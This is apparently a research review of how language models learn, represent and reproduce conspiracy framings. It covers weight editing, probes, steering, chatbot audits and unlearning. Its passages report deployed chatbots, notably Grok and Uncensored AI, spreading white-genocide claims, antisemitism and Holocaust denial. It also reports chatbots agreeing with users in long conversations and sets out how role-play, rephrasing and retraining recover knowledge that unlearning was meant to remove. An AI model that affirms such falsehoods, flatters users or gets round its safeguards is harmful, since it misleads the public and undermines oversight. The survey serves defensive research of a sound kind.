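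$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top},$$

ranked the components by their average curvature, and deleted those at the flat end.

Editing three late layers of OLMo 2 7B cut exact recitation of a set of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, and of famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method trained on examples of memorized text did nearly as well on the passages (6.0%) but left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8 and affected its other abilities unevenly.

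| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly fell, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%.

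Nobody has tried this edit on conspiracy material, but these results suggest that it would remove the wrong things. A popular theory appears in many texts, and a framing appears in texts on many subjects, so both should depend on the shared directions that the method keeps. The flat directions, which it removes, are more likely to hold exact paragraphs from a hoax site and the obscure details a good rebuttal needs, such as the blast-resistant glass at the Pentagon. The edited model should still be able to use a fact-check included in its prompt.

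### Confining memorization during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Memorization Sinks* that it is often too late to separate memorized text once training is over. They trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times each. When each repeated story ended in a string of random tokens, they could remove the memorized text afterwards with little damage. When the repeated text was all ordinary prose, as conspiracy articles are, removal did more harm or worked less well, apparently because the model had stored the stories using the same mechanisms it uses for language in general.

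Letting the repeated texts change only certain neurons made the model learn less well, and deleting those neurons still hurt it because the others had adapted to them. Ghosal and colleagues therefore kept 70% of the MLP neurons active for every text and made the other 30% a pool of "sinks". Each text's identifier switches on the same small set of sinks every time the text appears. Anything useful for many texts builds up in the shared neurons, while the wording of one text builds up in its sinks, where training on most other texts does not overwrite it. After training, the developer switches all the sinks off.

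In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained ones. General performance fell more in smaller models. The developer must also know which texts are copies of each other, although the method worked despite errors in about 10% of cases. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined user could still extract the text.

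If each article had its own identifier, the method would not remove a framing, because the shared neurons learn patterns that thousands of articles have in common. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that identifiers for a topic or a source might confine broader knowledge to the sinks. An identifier for "Moon landings" would put the hoax articles and NASA's own history in the same sinks, and switching them off would remove both. An identifier for conspiracy sites would keep the rebuttals, but the shared neurons would still learn the same claims from forums and other unlabeled sources.

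### Features and directions for conspiracy theories

Researchers can also look for conspiracy content in activations. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a combination of a few items from a long list of features. It computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d,$$

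where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most of the entries in $f$ at zero. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and a researcher guesses its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists several for GPT-2 Small with labels about conspiracy. Language models wrote these labels, which are not always consistent. One model labeled a feature "terms related to conspiracy and scheming", while another labeled the same feature "words related to conspiracy theories". A feature in a later layer is labeled as covering conspiracy theories and illegal activities, so it may respond to criminal conspiracy in court reports. A third, labeled "conspiratorial thinking", comes from the start of the model, where a token's state contains little or no information from the words around it, so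 the feature can detect the word "Illuminati" but not whether the sentence promotes or debunks a theory. These features are best understood as tracking vocabulary and topic.

To test whether a direction affects what a model writes, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the hidden state while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) comes closest to identifying a conspiracy direction. It builds a "Conspiracy" vector for Gemma 2 9B from sparse autoencoder features. The desired examples include "A shadow government is pulling the strings behind the scenes" and "Connect the dots." The undesired examples include remarks about the weather, a phone battery and a friend who got a job in government, along with a sentence about fact-checkers debunking an unnamed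 claim. Because the two sets differ in topic, framing and endorsement, steering with the vector can't show which of the three it represents, even if it makes the model write like a conspiracy theorist.

A more careful choice of examples could separate them. The comparisons below are suggestions, not experiments that anyone has reported.

| Texts to compare | What the difference could represent |
|---|---|
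| Moon-hoax articles and articles about gardening | Topic, framing or endorsement |
| Moon-hoax articles and news reports about the Moon landings | Framing or endorsement |
| "NASA staged the landings" and "Some people think NASA staged the landings" | Mainly endorsement |
| Plain and conspiratorial accounts of the same events, on many topics, some true and some false | Mainly framing |

Research on personas already builds vectors by subtracting one set of activations from another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) subtracts a model's average activations on good medical advice from those on bad medical advice, and adds the difference to another model's activations as it writes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) takes activations from a model playing a role and subtracts those of the same model as its usual assistant. These ready-made role vectors rivalled a vector built to control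 sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A researcher could make a conspiratorial persona vector in the same way, by having a model answer everyday questions first as a conspiracy theorist and then as its usual assistant. Using questions unrelated to known theories would bring the vector closer to capturing the conspiratorial framing rather than the content of particular theories.

Locating this knowledge may not require a sparse autoencoder. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested whether activations in Qwen3.6-27B show that the model recognizes the person or thing a question is about. The best single sparse-autoencoder feature scored 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and an ordinary linear probe scored 0.887, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some "probing" studies do not examine activations. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*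 (2025) probes models for conspiracy tendencies with survey questions, which measure the models' answers rather than their internal representations.

### Probes for truth

A truth probe is a linear probe fitted to true and false statements. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separated true from false statements in several model families and carried over from one subject to another. The choice of statements also matters, because a probe could succeed by recognizing the topic. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) prevents this by giving the model each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and asking whether the answer is correct.

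Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give a strong reason to be cautious about using such a probe to find out whether a model "really believes" that the Moon landings were staged. They fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each paired with both possible answers. In some examples, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer wrongly, so that the probe would not simply track the answer the model was about to give.

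The model then read a conversation in which an assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still classified the general questions correctly, but on questions about the subject of the conversation it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The same thing happened in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, including when Gemma wrote its own replies. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

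A long conversation with a believer in a conspiracy theory could plausibly have the same effect as one about chakras. The probe might mark the Moon-hoax claim as false after a neutral question and as true twenty messages later. It would then be tracking what counts as true in the current conversation, which is closer to whether the model endorses the claim than to the claim's topic, but isn't a fixed belief. A truth probe would also be the wrong tool for finding a framing, because a framing can accompany both true and false claims.

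### One claim and one framing

Claims and framings differ most clearly when one tries to edit them. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT require a fact to be expressed as a subject, a relation and an object. The Moon-hoax claim fits this form, as "the Moon landing", "took place in" and "a film studio". A researcher could corrupt the subject, restore hidden states one at a time to see which ones bring back "a film studio", and then edit the model to answer "the Sea of Tranquility" instead.

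Editing where the model places the Moon landing would deal with only one sentence of the theory. The summary that Levy and colleagues gave their judges also includes the claims that the astronauts never walked on the Moon and that somebody tampered with or destroyed photographs, telemetry tapes and rock samples. Each of these claims has its own subject and would need its own edit. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so changing what the model writes after "The Moon landing took place in" would not necessarily change what it writes after "The film studio was the site of". Slocum and colleagues also found that editing often implants one consequence of a fact without the others.

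Editing out a conspiracy claim may also stop the model from accurately describing what believers think. ROME averages its key over random openings so that the edit holds whatever text comes before the subject. That text could be "Hoax believers say that", so the edited model might complete "Hoax believers say that the Moon landing took place in" with "the Sea of Tranquility". Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be simple to check.

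"Every denial proves the plot" does not fit the three-part form. The denial can come from NASA, a vaccine regulator or the engineers of a collapsed bridge, so there is no fixed name to use as a key. There is also no fixed answer to write in, because the pattern is a rule for getting from one statement to another, and a model may take several sentences to apply it. *CounterMoral* (2026) extends ROME beyond plain facts. Its key is a phrase describing an action, and the edit changes the moral judgement that follows, but only for one action at a time. Editing the model's response to "NASA denied it" would leave its response to "the regulator denied it" to be edited separately, as would be the case for an unlimited number of other sources.

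No study appears to have localized a conspiracy framing in a model's weights or shown that a particular direction in its activations represents one. Causal tracing could be adapted to search for such a framing. A researcher could write prompts on many subjects in which an official denies something, corrupt the words that report the denial, and test whether restoring the same hidden states brings back the suspicious continuation in every prompt. If it did, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism, but given Hase and colleagues' results, it would not show where to intervene.

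Suppose the search succeeded and gave a direction $v$ of length 1. A developer could then stop a weight matrix $W$ from writing $v$ into the hidden state by replacing $W$ with $(I - vv^{\top})W$. Doing this throughout the model would affect how it processes prompts as well as how it generates text, because a transformer uses the same layers for both. If the model also relies on $v$ to detect when a user's message treats every denial as proof, the edit would make it worse at detecting this.

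## What prompts a model to reproduce a conspiracy framing

A model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If a user types "The Moon landing was" and a base model continues with a story about a film studio, the story came from the weights, because the input didn't contain it. If the user pastes in the same story and asks for a summary, the model only has to be able to summarize it.

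For an open model, a researcher can put a number on this difference. Let $y$ be the conspiracy text, $c$ the input that produced it, and $c_0$ a neutral input on the same topic. The quantity

$$\log\frac{P(y \mid c)}{P(y \mid c_0)}$$

is near zero if the model was about as likely to write the text after the neutral input, and large if the text depended on something in $c$. Outsiders can't calculate it for a closed chatbot, so they have to reason from what the input contained. The input includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, and any web pages that the chatbot retrieves.

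| Route | What the input supplies | What an affirmation shows about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening given to a base model | A topic | The model has probably learned the claim |
| Leading question | The claim, as something the user takes for granted | Little, except that any added details may come from training |
| Assigned persona | A kind of person, sometimes with beliefs | The model knows how such people talk |
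| Request to rewrite a text | The claim and the framing in full | Almost nothing about memorization |
| Long agreeable conversation | The user's claims and the model's earlier agreement | Little about the claim, more about a tendency to agree |
| System prompt | Instructions or supposed facts | Less, the more the instructions spell out |
| Retrieved web pages | The claim in a source's words | Little, unless the model repeats it with search turned off |

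### Popular falsehoods and larger models

Levy and colleagues gave GPT-2 neutral openings. The questions in *TruthfulQA* (Lin and colleagues, 2021) are nearly neutral, though asking who "really" caused 9/11 hints that the usual answer is wrong. The benchmark is known for the finding that larger models repeated more popular falsehoods. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Smaller models gave less informative answers and may have avoided some errors by saying little, but that doesn't explain why larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between given answers. The best model gave informative but false answers 42% of the time, compared with 6% for a human participant.

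This result describes older models with little or no post-training, which learned common misconceptions better as they grew. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) reports that leading models now routinely score above 90% on fixed benchmarks, but also that public benchmarks such as *TruthfulQA* inevitably enter the training data. A high score may therefore mean that a model has memorized the answers. Current assistants are much better at rejecting famous myths, but testing whether they reject unfamiliar ones requires new questions.

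### Survey answers and personas

Psychologists measure conspiracy belief by asking people how much they agree with general statements. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales gave 126 such statements to four open models, one at a time, and asked for an agreement rating from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The average ratings showed moderate agreement that officials hide the truth from the public (3.8) and that nothing happens by coincidence (3.4). Ratings were neutral or sceptical for statements about secret groups and distrust of science, and tended towards disagreement for statements about UFOs (2.2).

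Some of these statements are reasonable, such as the statement that the public never hears about many very important events. The models rated it 3.9, and people in an earlier survey rated it 4.1. Agreeing that events with no apparent connection often result from secret activities is a better sign of a conspiracy framing. The models' average rating for that statement was 3.8, plus or minus about half a point, compared with 2.9 for people.

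The models rated unrelated, deliberately odd statements close to neutral, which is evidence against the explanation that they scored highly on the survey because they agree with everything. One of the four, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, agreed more strongly with the conspiracy statements. Post-training may suppress some agreement that the model would otherwise express, or removing the safeguards may have made the model more agreeable in general.

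Corso and colleagues then described a person's age, sex, race, wealth and politics, and asked the models to predict that person's ratings. The predictions moved towards 3, which meant more agreement wherever a model had disagreed on its own. The models predicted more conspiracy belief for people who were older, poorer, non-white or Republican. Research on people partly supports this profile, but not for age. These predictions reflect what a model has learned about groups of people, including stereotypes, and are weak evidence of what it would assert as an assistant.

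In the last experiment, the system prompt listed beliefs from one theme, such as distrust of science. The researchers tried every pairing of a listed theme with a tested one, and the average ratings rose above 4.5, while ratings of the control statements hardly changed. Most of the pairings joined different themes, so in most cases the models could not simply agree with beliefs listed in the prompt. A list about scientists, for example, doesn't mention alien visitors, so the models must have learned from their training data that these beliefs go together. This is evidence that the models have generalized knowledge of the conspiracy mindset, but not that they tend to use it unprompted.

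Corso and colleagues accept that adopting a stated belief is ordinary instruction-following. They are concerned that the models did so without refusing, although models usually refuse more openly harmful requests, such as racist ones. Their experiments include no racist persona, so they don't measure that difference.

### Asking a model to rewrite conspiracy text

Bates and colleagues built the ConspirED dataset by labelling 1,974 passages from 59 articles with the CONSPIR traits. In the detection test, a model had to name either every trait in a passage or only the most prominent one. The score, macro-F1, balances missed traits against false alarms and is averaged over the traits. A perfect score is 100. The table gives each method's best result.

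| Method | All traits | Most prominent trait |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common trait | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| Small classifier trained on the passages | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.4 | 60.6 |
| Human annotators | 62.3 | 69.7 |

The models score fairly close to humans on the most prominent trait but well below them on the full set. The human score may be inflated, because it measures how closely the two annotators matched final labels that the researchers derived from the annotators' own work. Every passage contained at least one trait, so the test measures how well models tell the traits apart but not how well they tell conspiracy writing from ordinary writing.

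For the second test, Bates and colleagues chose 50 false claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, on subjects that ConspirED also covers. For each claim, they found the five most similar conspiracy passages and kept the most sensational one. They asked six models to make each claim and passage sound more journalistic, and sorted the 600 replies into three groups. A model complied if it rewrote the text without objection, equivocated if it flagged a problem but still engaged with the text, and deflected if it rejected the request.

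On average, the models complied with 40.3% of the conspiracy passages and 19.7% of the fact-checked claims. Llama 3.3 complied with 56% of the passages and 22% of the claims, GPT-4o with 54% and 30%, and Gemini with 42% and 20%. GPT-4o deflected only 6% of the 50 passages. DeepSeek-R1 deflected 2% of them but 48% of the claims. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most cautious with the passages, deflecting 44% of them and 48% of the claims.

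The researchers also ran GPT-4o on the whole dataset, and it deflected 10.3% of the passages. It was more likely to deflect when a passage assumed evil motives or treated counter-evidence as part of the plot. The other four traits made no significant difference.

Bates and colleagues conclude that conspiracy framings get past safeguards that stop comparable false claims. Their experiment measures how readily a model polishes a conspiracy text for a user. It provides almost no evidence about memorization, because the input contained the whole text. A model whose training data had no conspiracy articles could still have rewritten one.

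Even as a measure of propensity, the comparison is uneven. The conspiracy passages are 80 to 120 words long, while the fact-checked claims are single sentences. Editing a paragraph is a routine request, but to turn one false sentence into journalism, a model may have to invent the rest of the story. The fact-checked claims are also more likely to have appeared in training data alongside a verdict on their accuracy.

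Bates and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that length alone can't explain the results, because DeepSeek treated the two sources very differently while Claude deflected them about equally often. But models may respond differently to length, just as they may to framing. Claude also complied more often with the passages (28%) than with the claims (8%), a gap the same size as the average. The gap is therefore well supported, but its cause is still unclear.

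The three groups also distinguish replies by whether the model objected, not by whether the framing survived. A rewrite that changes "we know that vaccines are a way to control us" to "the author alleges that vaccines are a way to control people" counts as compliance, though it no longer affirms the claim. But Bates and colleagues found that equivocal replies often presented the conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate. A clearer experiment would state each claim in two paragraphs of equal length, one plain and one conspiratorial, and check the model's rewrites for the traits.

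Claude detected the traits about as well as GPT-4o did, with scores of 38.2 and 57.0, yet it deflected 44% of the passages, while GPT-4o deflected only 6%. So recognizing a framing doesn't determine whether a model will help spread it. The comparison covers only two models, both now superseded, and the detection prompt told them what to look for while the rewriting prompt did not.

### Claims from the system prompt or the conversation

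A chatbot may repeat a claim from its system prompt without treating it as fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, using invented facts and without focusing on conspiracies. They put a false fact in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked questions that depended on it. They counted an answer as belief only if it used the fact without citing the prompt. The unmodified model scored 9% on simple questions. When it used a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

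They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the model's middle layers into the words they make more likely. As the unmodified model processed an answer that accepted the false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared far more often than they did with an empty system prompt. These words seldom appeared in a model that Sutradhar and Roger had finetuned on documents asserting that fact. This suggests that a claim in an ordinary model's prompt produces different activations from a claim trained into the weights.

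Training can make it harder to tell whether a model's claim came from its prompt or its training data. After Sutradhar and Roger finetuned the model on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with each document's fact included in the prompt, it scored 86% on new facts. Further training made it cite the prompt even less often. So a chatbot's failure to mention its instructions is weak evidence that a conspiracy claim came from its training data.

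In a long conversation, the model's own replies become part of its input. Once it has agreed that the shadows in the Moon landing photographs look odd, it may be more likely to keep agreeing than to correct itself. The closest evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a conversation about chakras reversed a truth probe's ratings on that subject without changing the model's weights.

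Conversation can also lead a model to drop a claim. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, users said that authoritative sources disagreed with a fact. Models finetuned on the fact kept asserting it more often than models that had only read it in the prompt, much as Slocum and colleagues had found. A similar challenge might help show whether a chatbot has learned a conspiracy claim or just picked it up from the user.

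### Leading questions and web search

Most popular chatbots now search the web before answering news questions, so their answers draw on both training and search results. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, tested six of these chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One story blamed Ukraine for damage that Russian shelling had done to a historic Ukrainian monastery. Foreign propaganda overlaps with conspiracy material but is only a proxy for it.

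In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each false story, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery. The six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all of them rejected the premise about the monastery. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false story wholly unchallenged, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages were more likely to do so.

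Some of the other answers contained both errors and caveats. Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never reported it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had turned up.

Search probably supplied most of the material for both the false and true answers, because many of the stories were too recent to be in the training data. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Training may also have helped, since Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers have found that models do better when fact-checks enter their training data. Nobody repeated the test with search turned off, so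 it is unknown how much each contributed.

In earlier NewsGuard audits, how often chatbots repeated false claims depended heavily on how often they declined to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes an audit that tested ten AI tools with neutral, leading and malicious prompts. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

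Among prompts that received an answer, the share with a false claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. If the chatbots had stopped declining but answered as accurately as before, the share of all prompts that drew a false claim would have risen to about 26%. Unreliable search results are a likely explanation for the other nine points. If all the remaining answers were corrections, the share of all prompts that drew a correction also rose, from 51% to 65%.

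NewsGuard changes the claims it tests from one audit to the next, so the later figures don't form a clean trend. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% when asked in English, and attributes the gap to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language.

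A chatbot can have a high failure rate without affirming many falsehoods. In a second audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond.

New conspiracy theories are especially likely to benefit from the gaps in coverage that Alyukov and colleagues described, because believers can publish about an event before anyone has investigated it. Where such gaps exist, a handful of unreliable sources can shape a model's answer, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

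### Incidents in deployed chatbots

Several incidents involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X. In May 2025 it began to answer innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the victims of a deliberate extermination. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, as Gizmodo reported. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The changed prompt is a convincing explanation because the behaviour started suddenly and Grok brought up the same subject whatever people asked. The model's weights may still have supplied details that the prompt left out.

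In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. These instructions led Grok to match the tone and context of users' posts, even extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model.

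A few days later, Musk emphasized a different cause. In a post that Maginative quotes, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the model beneath the chatbot. Both accounts may be right. An instruction to match a post's tone can explain why Grok became hostile, but the instruction needn't contain any antisemitic tropes. Grok must have taken those from users' posts, its training data or both, and xAI didn't say in its explanation how much came from each.

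Web search caused a related problem in the next version, Grok 4. According to xAI's explanation in MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. It was thus drawing on reports of the earlier incident.

It is not known why a chatbot called Uncensored AI reproduces conspiracy framings. Its makers advertise unfiltered answers on controversial topics. Thomas and Schumann (2026), in *Uncensored AI*, a report for Euronews, tested it on false stories common in Europe, and it usually affirmed them. It described immigration as a population transfer engineered by "globalist elites", denied the Holocaust, and said that the EU rigs national elections. It completed the conspiracy framing by claiming that the rigging was not common knowledge because the EU had bribed or brainwashed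 most journalists.

These answers could come from a system prompt, finetuning, or a model without its usual safeguards. The company didn't reply to Euronews. Thomas and Schumann also found that the same question sometimes produced a more balanced answer. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers have posted screenshots of the chatbot's claims as support for conspiracy theories. Each screenshot shows only one answer, and followers can't tell how many others the influencer discarded.

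The cause of a Grok post from November 2025 is also unknown. Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were built for disinfection, a standard trope of Holocaust denial. It later described the answer as false and gave accurate information when the Associated Press tested it, according to the news agency UNB. X offered no explanation. The trope is decades old and common online, so Grok could have learned it in training, but it could also have found it through search or copied it from another post.

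Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X and said they would analyse how the AI functions, according to the European Jewish Congress article *French authorities probing Grok AI over "Holocaust-denying comments"*. They have since raided X's offices, according to PBS. To identify what caused the reply, they would need its complete input, including the system prompt and any search results, and would have to run the same version of the model many times with and without each part of that input.

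## Unlearning after training

If a finished model outputs the claim that NASA staged the Moon landings, its developer could retrain it from scratch without the texts that contain it, but this is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods instead finetune the model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the selected texts. Researchers built these methods to remove private details, copyrighted books and hazardous biology, so most of the evidence about them comes from those subjects. The test closest in subject to conspiracy theories uses two disinformation narratives about international politics.

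### Four ways to forget

Most methods finetune the model to minimize a sum of two losses,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The forget loss falls as the model loses what it learned from the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ from the forget set, it minimizes

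$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

which makes the continuation less probable without saying what should replace it. The push on a token's score still has a strength of $1 - p$, as in ordinary training, but now it grows towards 1 as $p$ falls. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) prints what can happen next: given passages from Harry Potter, a small model wrote the word "Harry" over and over. Developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set to slow the collapse, a combination called gradient difference.

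Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, changed the forget loss so that the push fades. If $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $r = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)$, their method, NPO, minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big].$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.40 once the text has become a million times less probable, and to 0.02 once it has become $10^{20}$ times less probable. A 50-token passage reaches the second figure when each token becomes 2.5 times less probable. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors in which researchers finetune a model on the authors' biographies and then try to remove some of the authors from it.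 Earlier methods worked poorly for removing a tenth of the authors, while NPO with a retain loss gave reasonable results for half.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations instead of output probabilities. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ the same state in the original model. The losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2,$$

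where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a large number. On forget texts, the later layers receive something close to noise. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the approach along with a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, at first used a less arbitrary direction. It took the activations for a prompt telling the model that it was a novice at, say, bioterrorism, and subtracted those for a prompt telling it that it was an expert. That version cut one 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

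Circuit breaking needs no chosen target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use the forget loss

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(h_\theta(x), h_0(x)))\big],$$

which reaches zero when the new state is perpendicular to the old one. The retain loss again holds other states in place. Its weight starts at zero and rises during training, while the weight on forgetting falls by half.

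Zou and colleagues targeted a kind of output rather than a subject. Their forget set contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, and their retain set includes ordinary conversations and refusals. When the trained model starts to write a harmful answer, its activations depart from their usual pattern and the answer becomes incoherent. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while a conversational quality score barely changed (8.05 to 8.00). Because this design targets what a model says, it is the closest of the four to the aim of stopping a model from affirming conspiracy theories while keeping its knowledge of them.

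### Rewording the question

Early tests of unlearned models used the same kind of question that the developer had used in unlearning. In 2024, Doshi and Stickland's *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* showed that such tests prove little. After unlearning with RMU or another method, simply rephrasing the questions or adding five worked examples to the prompt could raise accuracy on the supposedly lost material more than tenfold.

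Newer methods have much the same weakness. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO to a 3-billion-weight Llama model that had learned about the TOFU authors. By the benchmark's measure, several of the unlearned models behaved almost like a model that had never seen the two authors to be forgotten. A second model wrote prompts to extract the facts, using role-play, false authority, hypothetical questions and half-finished sentences, and revised the ones that failed. These prompts recovered material in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered almost nothing (2.95%).

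The high figures are rough, partly because the test covered only 40 questions. An automated judge counted any answer scoring above 0.2 as a leak, and a human check of ten answers matched its verdict on seven. Even so, scores this close to the original model's suggest that unlearning mostly taught the model not to respond to one style of question.

### Probes and retraining

A linear probe may avoid the wording problem because it reads activations directly. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, probes trained on the unlearned model could not recover the hazardous knowledge. But RMU scrambles the activations that a probe reads, and the weights may still hold the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that RMU models pass probe tests but can still produce the answers when given carefully written prompts.

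They proposed a stricter test. Suppose a developer unlearns the dates of several hundred events. The tester retrains the model on four fifths of the dates and asks about the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so if the model now answers correctly, the remaining dates must still have been in its weights. The score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

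Deeb and Roger used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to make Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, then finetuned it on some of those facts to see whether the others came back. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Facts learned in a separate round of finetuning may be harder to recover, so benchmarks such as TOFU, which use invented facts, may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

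Retraining can bring back unlearned answers even when it doesn't involve the same kind of fact. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) retrained unlearned models on harmless texts that contained none of the answers. The table shows how much of the original model's answers reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Material removed | Method | After unlearning | After retraining on nonsense Latin | After retraining on the general subject | After retraining on closely related text |
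|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Hazardous knowledge | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Hazardous knowledge | NPO | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The measure counts shared word sequences, so some of the rise may come from the model writing fluent sentences again. That probably explains why even nonsense Latin produced a rise. The larger rise after related text is harder to explain this way. If the same is true of conspiracy material, a company that finetunes an unlearned model on ordinary articles about spaceflight could unintentionally bring back some of the hoax theory.

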